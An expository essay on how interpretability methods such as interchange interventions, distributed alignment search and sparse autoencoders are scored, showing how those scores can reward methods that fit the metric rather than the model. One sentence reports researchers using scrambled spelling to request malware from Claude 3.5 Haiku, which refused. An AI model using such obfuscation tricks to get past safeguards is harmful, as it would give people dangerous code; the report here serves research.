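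The comparison also favours methods that reverse the property over methods that remove it. If BERT relies entirely on the subject's number, reversing it should make nearly every answer wrong, while removing it should leave BERT guessing between two forms and right about half the time. A perfect removal would therefore have only about half the effect of a perfect reversal. Damage can also inflate the effect. The gradient methods affected the task most at settings beyond their most reliable ones, where selectivity was much lower.

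Kumar and colleagues' classifiers avoid both biases because the correct effect is known to be zero. A matching set of classifiers that had to use the concept would also expose erasers that do too little. For a model whose use of a property is unknown, the original AlterRep paper, *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), predicts where an effect should appear. Changing how BERT represents relative clauses should alter its verb errors in sentences where such a clause contains a distracting noun, but not in other sentences. An intervention that did nothing would leave the errors unchanged in both kinds of sentence, and one that damaged BERT in general would change them in both.

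## Interventions trained on the score that later validates them

Preferring interventions with large effects is a more serious problem when researchers train the intervention to produce the effect. Ablation and concept removal test what a model does without some information. Other methods change one piece of information and check whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. Their score rises whenever the output moves to the predicted answer, regardless of how the intervention caused the change, so it doesn't reward gentler interventions.

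### Swapping a value between two runs

Suppose someone proposes that a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, by adding the ones digits, carrying a one if the sum exceeds 9, and then adding the tens digits and the carry. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate the test with two sums:

1. Run the model on 18 + 11, where nothing carries, and store the activation that supposedly holds the carry.
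2. Run it on 27 + 64, where the carry is 1 and the answer is 91, but insert the stored value.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm. The tens digits give 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 and the ones digit is still 1, so the algorithm predicts 81.

If the model also answers 81, network and algorithm agree on this pair. The procedure is an interchange intervention. It is the same operation as copying a component's value from the Italy prompt into the France prompt, except that an algorithm predicts the exact result. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy:

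IIA = share of input pairs on which the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's output after the same swap

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), if IIA is 1 for every variable in the algorithm, every possible intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and the network.

### Learning where to make the swap

A variable can be spread across several neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a network that computes "p and q". Unit 1 is 0.94p − 0.34q, unit 2 is 0.34p + 0.94q, and the network answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. The researcher wants to change p from 0 to 1 while q stays at 1. Under the algorithm, the answer should then be "true".

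| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0, q = 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| p = 1, q = 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| Top run with unit 1 copied from the second run | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | false |
| Top run with p copied after a rotation | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

Copying unit 1 fails because both units mix p and q. Rotating the pair by 20 degrees separates p and q into their own coordinates. The researcher copies the p coordinate, rotates back, and gets the predicted answer.

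In a large network nobody knows the right rotation, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's output after each swap as close as possible to the algorithm's. Researchers then report the learned rotation's IIA, which is the quantity the training was designed to increase. The main tables in the 2023 paper even report IIA on the training inputs.

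A high score can still carry some information, because a rotation can't produce one for every algorithm. One of the paper's tasks is to decide whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. For an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results, DAS reached an IIA of 100%, while the best match with groups of individual neurons reached 73%. For an algorithm that stores the first object and leaves everything else to the last step, DAS stayed near 50%, which is chance.

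But a method could score perfectly and still misidentify what the activations held. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a subspace with 100% IIA for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A further search split that subspace almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words, so the model had stored the words rather than the relation between them.

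Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. They concluded that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The test also shows that DAS has more room to do so in larger layers, and language models have very large layers.

### Any algorithm in any network

A rotation can isolate a variable only if the variable lies along straight directions in activation space. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) mentions small recurrent networks that instead store a symbol's identity in an activation's direction and its place in the sequence in the activation's size. To find such variables, a researcher would have to replace the rotation with a more flexible map, which must be reversible so that the altered values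 can go back into the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network, with perfect IIA, under five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- in every layer, different inputs give different activations
- in every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it
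- the network is big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in order
- the network solves the task

Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. Since each activation identifies its input, the activation after a swap identifies both inputs. The map can then send it to an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The last condition covers runs without a swap, where the network has to give the right answer by itself.

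The conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that untrained transformers with unlimited numerical precision almost certainly meet the second, and they consider the third realistic for language models, though there are exceptions.

Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps in their experiments. On the task with two pairs of objects, the third layer had seemed to match the algorithm much less well than the first when the maps were rotations. With the more flexible maps, that difference vanished and IIA was close to its maximum in all three layers. IIA also exceeded 80% when the network being studied was untrained. For the algorithm that stores the first object, IIA stayed near 50%, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. They think their maps were too small to find it.

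They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the Mary and John task. The algorithm finds which of the two names is repeated and answers with the other. Only the two largest models learn this task in training, yet IIA reached 100% in untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they do not solve the task. An untrained model has not learned to pick the right name, so the trained map must have supplied that ability.

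### Why fresh inputs do not settle it

Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on held-out sentences, so the maps had not simply memorised their training examples. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't show whether the network follows a rule or the map has learned one, because either rule would carry over to new sentences of the same kind. But when the test sentences used names that never occurred in training, IIA was low, so the map's rule had depended on particular names.

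The obvious remedy is to limit the map's complexity. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect IIA both before training and throughout it. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only as training progressed, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. Reporting the simplest map that achieves high IIA would therefore distinguish the trained model from the untrained one.

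However, nobody has a principled way to set the limit. If it is too strict, researchers miss variables that the network stores in a complicated form, and if it is too loose, they can find anything. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers did not resolve the same argument about probes, where a powerful probe can learn a property that the model never extracted. Sutter and colleagues lean towards rotations in this case because the IIA of rotations follows the model's own progress, but they admit they cannot justify this preference formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

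Geiger, Harding and Icard replied to this result later in 2025. They accept it, and even grant that a network implements any algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map gives a researcher control over the output. But they argue that not every such match explains anything. A good explanation should predict behaviour beyond the cases used to find it. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by checking whether the two items are the same, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. An arbitrary map gives no reason to expect that the match will hold in new cases.

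This is a good answer to the criticism that the whole approach is uninformative, and the failure on new names supports it. It also means granting the narrower criticism that high IIA on familiar inputs is not enough. The reply gives no general rule for choosing maps. According to the reply, the right limits probably differ between tasks and kinds of system.

### A swap that works through a dormant pathway

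Even a single direction can pass validation for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that returns its input x. Its three hidden units are x, 0 and x, and its output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Unit 1 has no connection to the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in values from a run on 3.

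| What the researcher copies | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 3 | 3 |
| Unit 1 | 3, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 3 |

Copying the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 works exactly as well as copying unit 3, which carries the signal. The two runs differ along that direction only because unit 1 differs. But moving the activation along it also raises the normally dormant unit 2, which changes the output.

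Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2-small on the Mary and John task. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which name comes first, once inside the feed-forward block of layer 8 and once in the running total of activations that later layers read. The illusion can easily arise in feed-forward blocks. This one has 3,072 internal values but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions cannot affect anything downstream. The table shows how much of the right name's lead over the wrong one disappeared after copying activations from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the intended effect.

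| What they copied | Feed-forward block | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that later layers cannot read. Copying the whole block, which includes everything the direction could contain, slightly strengthened the right answer. In the running total, all three versions worked. ("Disconnected" there means unreadable by the three heads that do most of the name copying.)

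Testing on held-out data again did not reveal the problem, even though the test sentences had different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. The direction in the block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the running total, but Makelov and colleagues argue that a 46.7% loss is large for a single component.

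### Whether the dormant pathway is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. According to *Parasite Features*, they argued that nothing forces earlier layers to write only where later layers read, so a direction that faithfully represents a variable may lie partly in dimensions that later layers do not read. Relying on those dimensions therefore does not prove that there is an illusion.

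Makelov and colleagues' own results partly support this. They consider the direction in the running total faithful, yet it also had a disconnected part. They also acknowledge that the labels in their small network are arbitrary, since after a suitable rotation of the hidden units, the supposedly illusory direction takes over the role of unit 3. They think the distinction is real in GPT-2, because such a rotation there would have to mix the activations of separate components. The reply weakens any test that relies only on finding a disconnected part. It is less able to explain why copying the entire block had no such effect. The block may contain two representations of name order that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that nearly every such block does.

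*Parasite Features* describes a related problem that can arise without ignored dimensions. Suppose one direction separates the inputs by some property and an unrelated direction steers the output. The paper proves that if the inputs separate cleanly enough, a reversible linear map can join the two directions, so that swapping the property changes the output. It proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the researchers trained an intervention under which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have and the model had no reason to learn.

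Unlike the previous example, the carry in addition is a plausible hypothesis. Rotations had failed to find it in Llama-3.1-8B. *Parasite Features* used a slightly more flexible method, following the rotation with a linear map on just two coordinates, and the swaps then worked well. Yet deleting those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at 99.1%. The researchers note that backup components could hide a real effect. A more telling result is that the same kind of map could make the carry shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which no method of addition would do. The model may still compute a carry in some other form.

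Checking that altered activations stay close to normal ones, as Grant and colleagues recommend, may miss this problem. The steering direction can be active in ordinary use, so the swap may produce an activation that often occurs on other inputs. A more direct control is to train the same kind of intervention for a nonsensical algorithm that the model certainly does not follow. If that algorithm scores as well as the plausible one, the score is not evidence for either.

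### Asking for a change and for everything else to stay the same

A score that measures only whether an intervention causes the right change also rewards interventions that change too much. Suppose a researcher wants to change only the country that a model associates with Paris, by copying in activations from a prompt about Tokyo. Copying all of them would make the model answer "Japan", but it would probably also change the continent and the language. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark built on such attributes, therefore tests both whether an intervention changes the target attribute and whether it leaves the others alone. These cause and isolation scores serve much the same purpose as completeness and selectivity.

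| Intervention | Target changes | Other attributes stay |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nothing | 0% | 100% |
| Copy everything | 100% | 0% |
| Copy only the country | 100% | 100% |

In this idealised case, each trivial strategy fails completely on one score. Ordinary DAS is trained only to produce the change, so nothing in its training protects the other attributes. *RAVEL* adds a version trained for several goals at once, which did best of all the methods tested on Llama2-7B. Its lead again comes partly from training for what the benchmark measures.

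The cause and isolation scores measure an intervention's effect on the output, not the mechanism that produces it. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, copying the halfway direction gives the same output as copying unit 3 for every pair of inputs. If the network had other outputs that did not depend on these units, neither intervention would change them, and both would get perfect scores for cause and isolation.

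## Reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows which features a language model uses, so researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how closely its sum of features matches the activation and how few features it needs. SAE training optimises both measures, so the training target is also the score, as it is with learned swaps.

### What training optimises

For an activation x, the SAE computes a strength f for every feature in the dictionary, and most of these strengths are zero. It then adds up the features' directions d in those proportions, plus a constant b:

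x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss as

training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + ...)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The rest is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, and the researcher chooses its weight λ. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

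The penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that stay active. If an activation contains a single feature of strength 1 and λ is 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f. This is lowest at f = 0.5, so the SAE outputs half the true strength. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem with an SAE that keeps only the k largest strengths, sets the rest to zero, and trains mainly on reconstruction error.

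To compare SAEs, researchers plot reconstruction error against L0, the average number of active features per token, and prefer the SAE with the lower error at the same L0. The plot shows how well each SAE achieved its training objective, not whether it found the model's features. Gao and colleagues give an extreme case in which an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature, by having an entry for each activation. This SAE would be a lookup table, like the unlimited maps that match any algorithm to any network.

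### Loss recovered depends on the ablation

Reconstruction error treats all parts of an activation alike, although the model may ignore some parts and depend heavily on others. Researchers therefore also report loss recovered, which depends on how well the model predicts the next token with x̂ in place of x:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − clean loss) / (loss with x ablated − clean loss)

The clean loss is the loss of the intact model. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that raises the loss as much as the ablation does scores 0%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use zero ablation as the baseline, as does *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs.

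Suppose the clean loss is 3.0 nats and the reconstruction raises it to 3.18.

| Baseline | Loss with x ablated | Rise from ablation | Rise from reconstruction | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 12.0 | 9.0 | 0.18 | 98% |
| A gentler ablation | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 88% |

The SAE does the same damage in both rows. A rise of 0.18 nats means the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about a sixth (as a geometric mean).

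A harsh ablation exaggerates a component's importance, but it hides what an SAE loses, because the damage from the ablation is in the denominator of the reconstruction score. Someone who wanted an SAE to look good would therefore choose the harshest replacement. The most demanding baseline that removes all information about the input would be the constant that minimises the loss, as in optimal ablation.

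The baseline cannot change the ranking of SAEs trained on the same activations, because they all have the same denominator. But it can mislead when researchers compare layers or models. Suppose an SAE at another layer raises the loss by 0.05, and ablating that layer raises it by 1.0. Its loss recovered is 95%, which is worse than the 98% above, even though it raises the loss by less than a third as much.

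### The same loss measured in training compute

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on loss recovered, measured against zero ablation. They gave this figure only in a footnote, because zeroing these activations damages the model so much that even a very poor explanation can score well.

They preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 had the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The two figures describe the same SAE. They seem so different partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute.

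The compute measure needs no ablation, and it compares the damaged model with a recognisably weaker one. However, it requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which few researchers outside large companies have. Models with equal loss can also behave differently, since a smaller model and GPT-4 with an SAE inserted might do badly on different text.

### Raw losses, and a second inflated denominator

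The raw rise in loss doesn't depend on a choice of baseline. Delisle and Tan (2026) measured it for nine models on Wikipedia text in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Their SAEs had 64 active features per token and dictionaries with four times as many features as an activation has values. The last column shows results for a modified SAE.

| Model | Clean loss (nats) | Rise with SAE | Rise with modified SAE |
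|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.96 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.54 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.95 | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.11 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The ordinary SAE lowers the probability of the correct next token by 8% to 21%. These SAEs are small and were trained on only five million tokens, so larger ones would probably lower it less.

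Delisle and Tan were mainly interested in another common score, the share of the activations' variance that an SAE explains. Language models often produce a few enormous values on a few tokens, and these massive activations put most of the variance in a single direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

unexplained share overall = w × (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

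In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction's share of the variance, w, is about 0.999. The SAE reproduced that direction almost perfectly and left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, but it explained 99.96% of the variance overall. An SAE that reproduced only the dominant direction would have explained about 99.9%. As with zero ablation, the score's denominator includes a very large term that is easy to get right.

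Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction from the activations before training the modified SAE, then add its exact value back to the reconstruction. The improvement probably comes more from freeing features for other uses than from supplying this exact value, because ordinary SAEs already reproduced that part of the activation nearly perfectly. On tokens with massive activations in three of the models, an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features on the dominant direction.

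Two SAEs can also have the same reconstruction error and sparsity but very different features. Delisle and Tan added a penalty on feature strengths to GPT-2 SAEs already limited to 64 active features. The average number of active features barely changed (64.0 to 63.5), and the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction stayed at 13.9%. But the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared in another training run rose from 6% to 95%.

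Without the penalty, an SAE can represent the dominant direction with many different sets of features whose components in other directions cancel. Ablating one feature breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so these arbitrary features rank as the most important. A feature that depends on the random seed is a poor candidate for something the model uses, though one that reappears in every run could still be wrong.

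### When the wrong dictionary reconstructs better

A correct dictionary can score worse than an incorrect one on the standard plot of reconstruction error against sparsity. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88. The trained SAE would therefore look better on the plot, although every entry in its dictionary was a mixture of several features.

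Their smallest example shows why mixing features reduces reconstruction error. Features A and B have perpendicular directions and strength 1. A occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both occur in 40%, and neither in 20%. The SAE has two dictionary entries but can use only one at a time. With the correct dictionary, which has one entry for A and one for B, the SAE can reproduce only one feature when both are present, for a squared error of 1.

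If a mixture that points along 0.6A + 0.4B replaces the entry for A, the squared error is the squared length of the input minus the squared length of its projection onto the mixture. This is 1 − 0.692 = 0.308 when the input is A alone, and 2 − 1.923 = 0.077 when it contains both features.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Squared error, correct entry | Squared error, mixed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
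| A | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
| A and B | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The mixed entry makes the reconstruction slightly wrong when A occurs alone, but it recovers most of B when both occur. An even better solution keeps the entry for A and points the other at A + B. This gives zero error on every input, with never more than one active entry, and leaves the dictionary with no entry for B itself. (B never occurs without A here, so one could argue that the pair deserves an entry. The trouble is that the reconstruction score cannot settle that.)

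Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for perpendicular features and a simplified SAE. If some inputs contain more features than the SAE may use, changing the correct dictionary slightly towards a mixture lowers the expected error. Training therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even when it starts there. They confirm this with five features, two of them active on average, by starting an SAE at the correct dictionary with an L0 of 1.8. Each entry picked up positive amounts of features that tended to occur with its own feature, and negative amounts of features that tended not to. They suggest that in a language model, an entry for French poetry could contain a negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

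Karvonen and colleagues found that gains on the curve of fidelity against sparsity do not reliably carry over to other tests, so they call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging SAEs. The artificial example casts doubt on "necessary" as well, because a correct SAE would score worse than an incorrect one when L0 is too low.

The problem arises only when an SAE's L0 is below the true number of active features, which is unknown for language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating this number from the average similarity between dictionary entries, since entries that share a mixed-in feature point in more similar directions. In their artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the method gave an estimate of about 200 to 250, while most public SAEs with a reported L0 have one below 100. SAEs in the estimated range were also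 the best at detecting labelled concepts from a few entries, which is useful evidence because they weren't trained for that task.

They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, because its minimum can be broad. A good score also could not show by itself that a dictionary is correct. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, so a meaningless dictionary could score well.

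### Adding the error back

An SAE's imperfections are a nuisance for anyone who wants to use its features to explain how a model reached an answer. A common solution is to keep the part that the SAE missed, e = x − x̂, as an extra node in the explanation. The model then receives

x̂ + e = x̂ + (x − x̂) = x

and gives exactly its original output. This holds however bad the SAE is. If the true value is 10 and the SAE reconstructs 7, the error node supplies 3. If the SAE reconstructs 0, the error node supplies all 10. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, note that circuit analysis with SAE features relies on large error terms of this kind.

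*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses error nodes in attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to reproduce the outputs of feed-forward blocks. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed outputs of that layer's block and all later ones.

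Ameisen and colleagues replaced every feed-forward block in an 18-layer model with the transcoder's reconstruction, and the resulting model's top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because they had left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with over 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, they then added the reconstruction errors back and fixed the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their original values. This corrected version matches the original exactly on that prompt because of how they built it, so the evidence about the transcoder comes from the 50% agreement. They state that the exact match doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

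### How much runs through the error nodes

With perfect agreement guaranteed, the useful information is how much of the explanation depends on error nodes. These nodes influence others but have no inputs of their own in the graph, so a path traced backwards from the output stops there. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of every connection, scale each node's incoming connections to add up to 1, and add up the strengths of all paths to the output. From these they compute two scores:

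- the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt without meeting an error node
- a more lenient score, which is the share of each node's input that comes from features or words, with more weight for nodes that matter more to the output

Suppose a word influences one feature, which influences another, which influences the output. If the two features and the output each get 20% of their input from error nodes, the lenient score is 80%. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, because each step loses a fifth of what remains.

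On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 80% on the lenient measure and 61% on the strict one. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 78% and 37%. The strict score may overstate the improvement, because letting a feature contribute to several layers shortens the paths, and shorter paths pass through fewer error nodes even if each step is no better explained. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

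Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that shortening paths can also misrepresent the model. On a prompt about capitals, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version combined these steps and hid this interaction. If the original model works that way, the graph with the shorter paths is less faithful.

Error nodes can also hide the whole explanation. When the researchers used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, it refused, but the graph could not show what had led to the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

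### Testing the graph by changing features

Interventions provide more independent evidence, because adding the errors back doesn't guarantee that the graph will predict what happens when a feature is changed. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model, compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph, and found a rank correlation of 0.72.

They also made the same changes in the original model and the corrected version. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew in later layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but predicted the size of the effects less well, so lower reconstruction error did not mean a closer match in mechanism. The researchers suspect that the fixed rescaling factors are part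 of the cause.

The case studies usually changed groups of related features together, tried several layers, and used the layer with the largest effect. This makes a visible effect more likely, so the case studies are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

### What SAE error contains

Engels and colleagues found that SAE error has a good deal of structure, so leaving it unexplained may matter more than if it were random noise. They used SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tried to predict the error from the original activation with a linear map. For most layers, the map predicted between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. It predicted the error vector itself less well, explaining between 15% and 72% of the variance. Large SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones.

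The predictable part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows, which suggests that this part contains features the SAE has not yet learned. The remainder stayed about constant in the middle layers when the researchers increased the dictionary's size at a fixed L0. A new SAE trained on this remainder had features that were harder to interpret than those of one trained on the predictable part, and it left more of the variance unexplained (59% compared with 54%). Engels and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs alone may never remove the remainder. Features from earlier components of the model predicted at most about 10% of the total error, so extending the graph backwards would explain little of what error nodes contribute.

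Both parts affect the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is safe to ignore. SAE error can look unusually harmful for its size, depending on what it is compared with. As Engels and colleagues recount, a 2024 study by Wes Gurnee found that SAE reconstructions raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. Later experiments instead used shifts along the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared.

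## Whether sparse autoencoder benchmarks can tell real features from random ones

Because a wrong dictionary can reconstruct activations better than the correct one, researchers also test individual SAE features. They check what a feature responds to and what happens when they change it. Karvonen and colleagues collected several of these tests in SAEBench. The tests examine an SAE's encoder, which determines when each feature fires and how strongly, and its decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction.

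### Five scores and how they choose features

| Score | What goes in | What it measures | How it chooses features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Passages on which a feature does and does not fire | How well a language model predicts the firing from a short description | At random |
| Sparse probing | Texts with and without a concept | Accuracy of a probe that sees only a few features | Largest difference in average strength between the two sets of texts |
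| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Texts labelled for a wanted and an unwanted attribute | How much of a probe's bias disappears when the features are zeroed | Largest difference in average strength for the unwanted attribute |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Texts from several classes | Damage to one class's probe minus average damage to the others | Largest damage to that class's probe |
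| RAVEL | Prompts about cities and other entities | Average of the cause and isolation scores | A trained mask selects which features to copy |

In automated interpretability, one language model reads the passages that most strongly activate a feature and writes a description of the feature, such as "sentiment terms". A second model then uses the description to predict which test passages activate the feature.

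SCR starts with a deliberately biased probe. Suppose every doctor in its training data is a man and everyone else is a woman, so the probe can identify doctors by gender. On balanced data it gets 65% right, while a probe trained on unbiased data gets 95%. If zeroing the ten features most associated with gender raises the biased probe to 80%, it has closed half the gap, for a score of 0.5. In TPP, if zeroing ten features lowers the accuracy of the probe for nurses by 20 points and that of the probes for other professions by 4 points on average, the score is 0.16. Karvonen and colleagues use zeroing because changing a few features can alter a model's behaviour even when many others carry the same concept. Zeroing removes the concept completely only if the researcher has found every feature that carries it.

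Every score except automated interpretability uses the features that suit it best. Among the scores that involve no training, TPP goes furthest, because it picks features by the damage that makes up half of its score. RAVEL trains its mask to produce the edit that it then measures. The best of tens of thousands of features will look fairly good even if all of them are random, though a good score is not guaranteed, because the SAE was trained without these labels. Testing on new examples does not remove the advantage from selection, because a random direction can have a real but weak correlation with a concept. Applying the same selection to a random SAE shows how large the advantage is.

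### Partly random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did this with three baselines, mainly on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had 73,728 features.

- In the Frozen Decoder, the feature directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder's weights stay random. Training adjusts the decoder directions and how strong a signal must be for a feature to fire.
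- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions start at random and can move, but training pulls a direction back whenever its cosine similarity with its starting point falls below 0.8.

The paper's summary combines results from two baselines. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL score). The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing. The table shows each SAE's full scores, with about 160 active features per token.

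| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The researchers also drew the Frozen Decoder's random directions to match the covariance of real activations, which gave it some advantage. With directions drawn uniformly, its accuracy with one feature was 0.669.

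Both baselines with restricted decoders are weak controls for interpretability and probing, because those two scores depend only on when features fire, which training could still change. Chanin (2026) demonstrated this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling a trained SAE's decoder directions among its features. Chanin also tested an SAE with entirely random weights, adjusted to have the same number of active features.

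| Score | Trained SAE | Shuffled directions | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| SCR, ten features | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten features | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling made the last three scores much worse but left the first two unchanged, so the Frozen Encoder is the fairer control for interpretability and probing. It did noticeably worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability. Its probing accuracy was 0.638, close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got by probing raw activation values without an SAE.

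### Why the Soft-Frozen Decoder is hard to interpret

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the most striking baseline, because it matches the trained SAE on editing, which does depend on the directions. It is also the hardest to interpret, because keeping each direction within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its starting point leaves a lot of room for learning. This allows a rotation of about 37 degrees, so a direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

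*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* argues that these directions almost certainly can't represent the model's features. It calculates a chance of less than one in 10^315 that a given feature lies within reach of any of the 73,728 starting points. But that is the chance of an exact match, and a direction with a similarity of 0.6 could still be good enough for editing, especially if a trained encoder controls when it is used.

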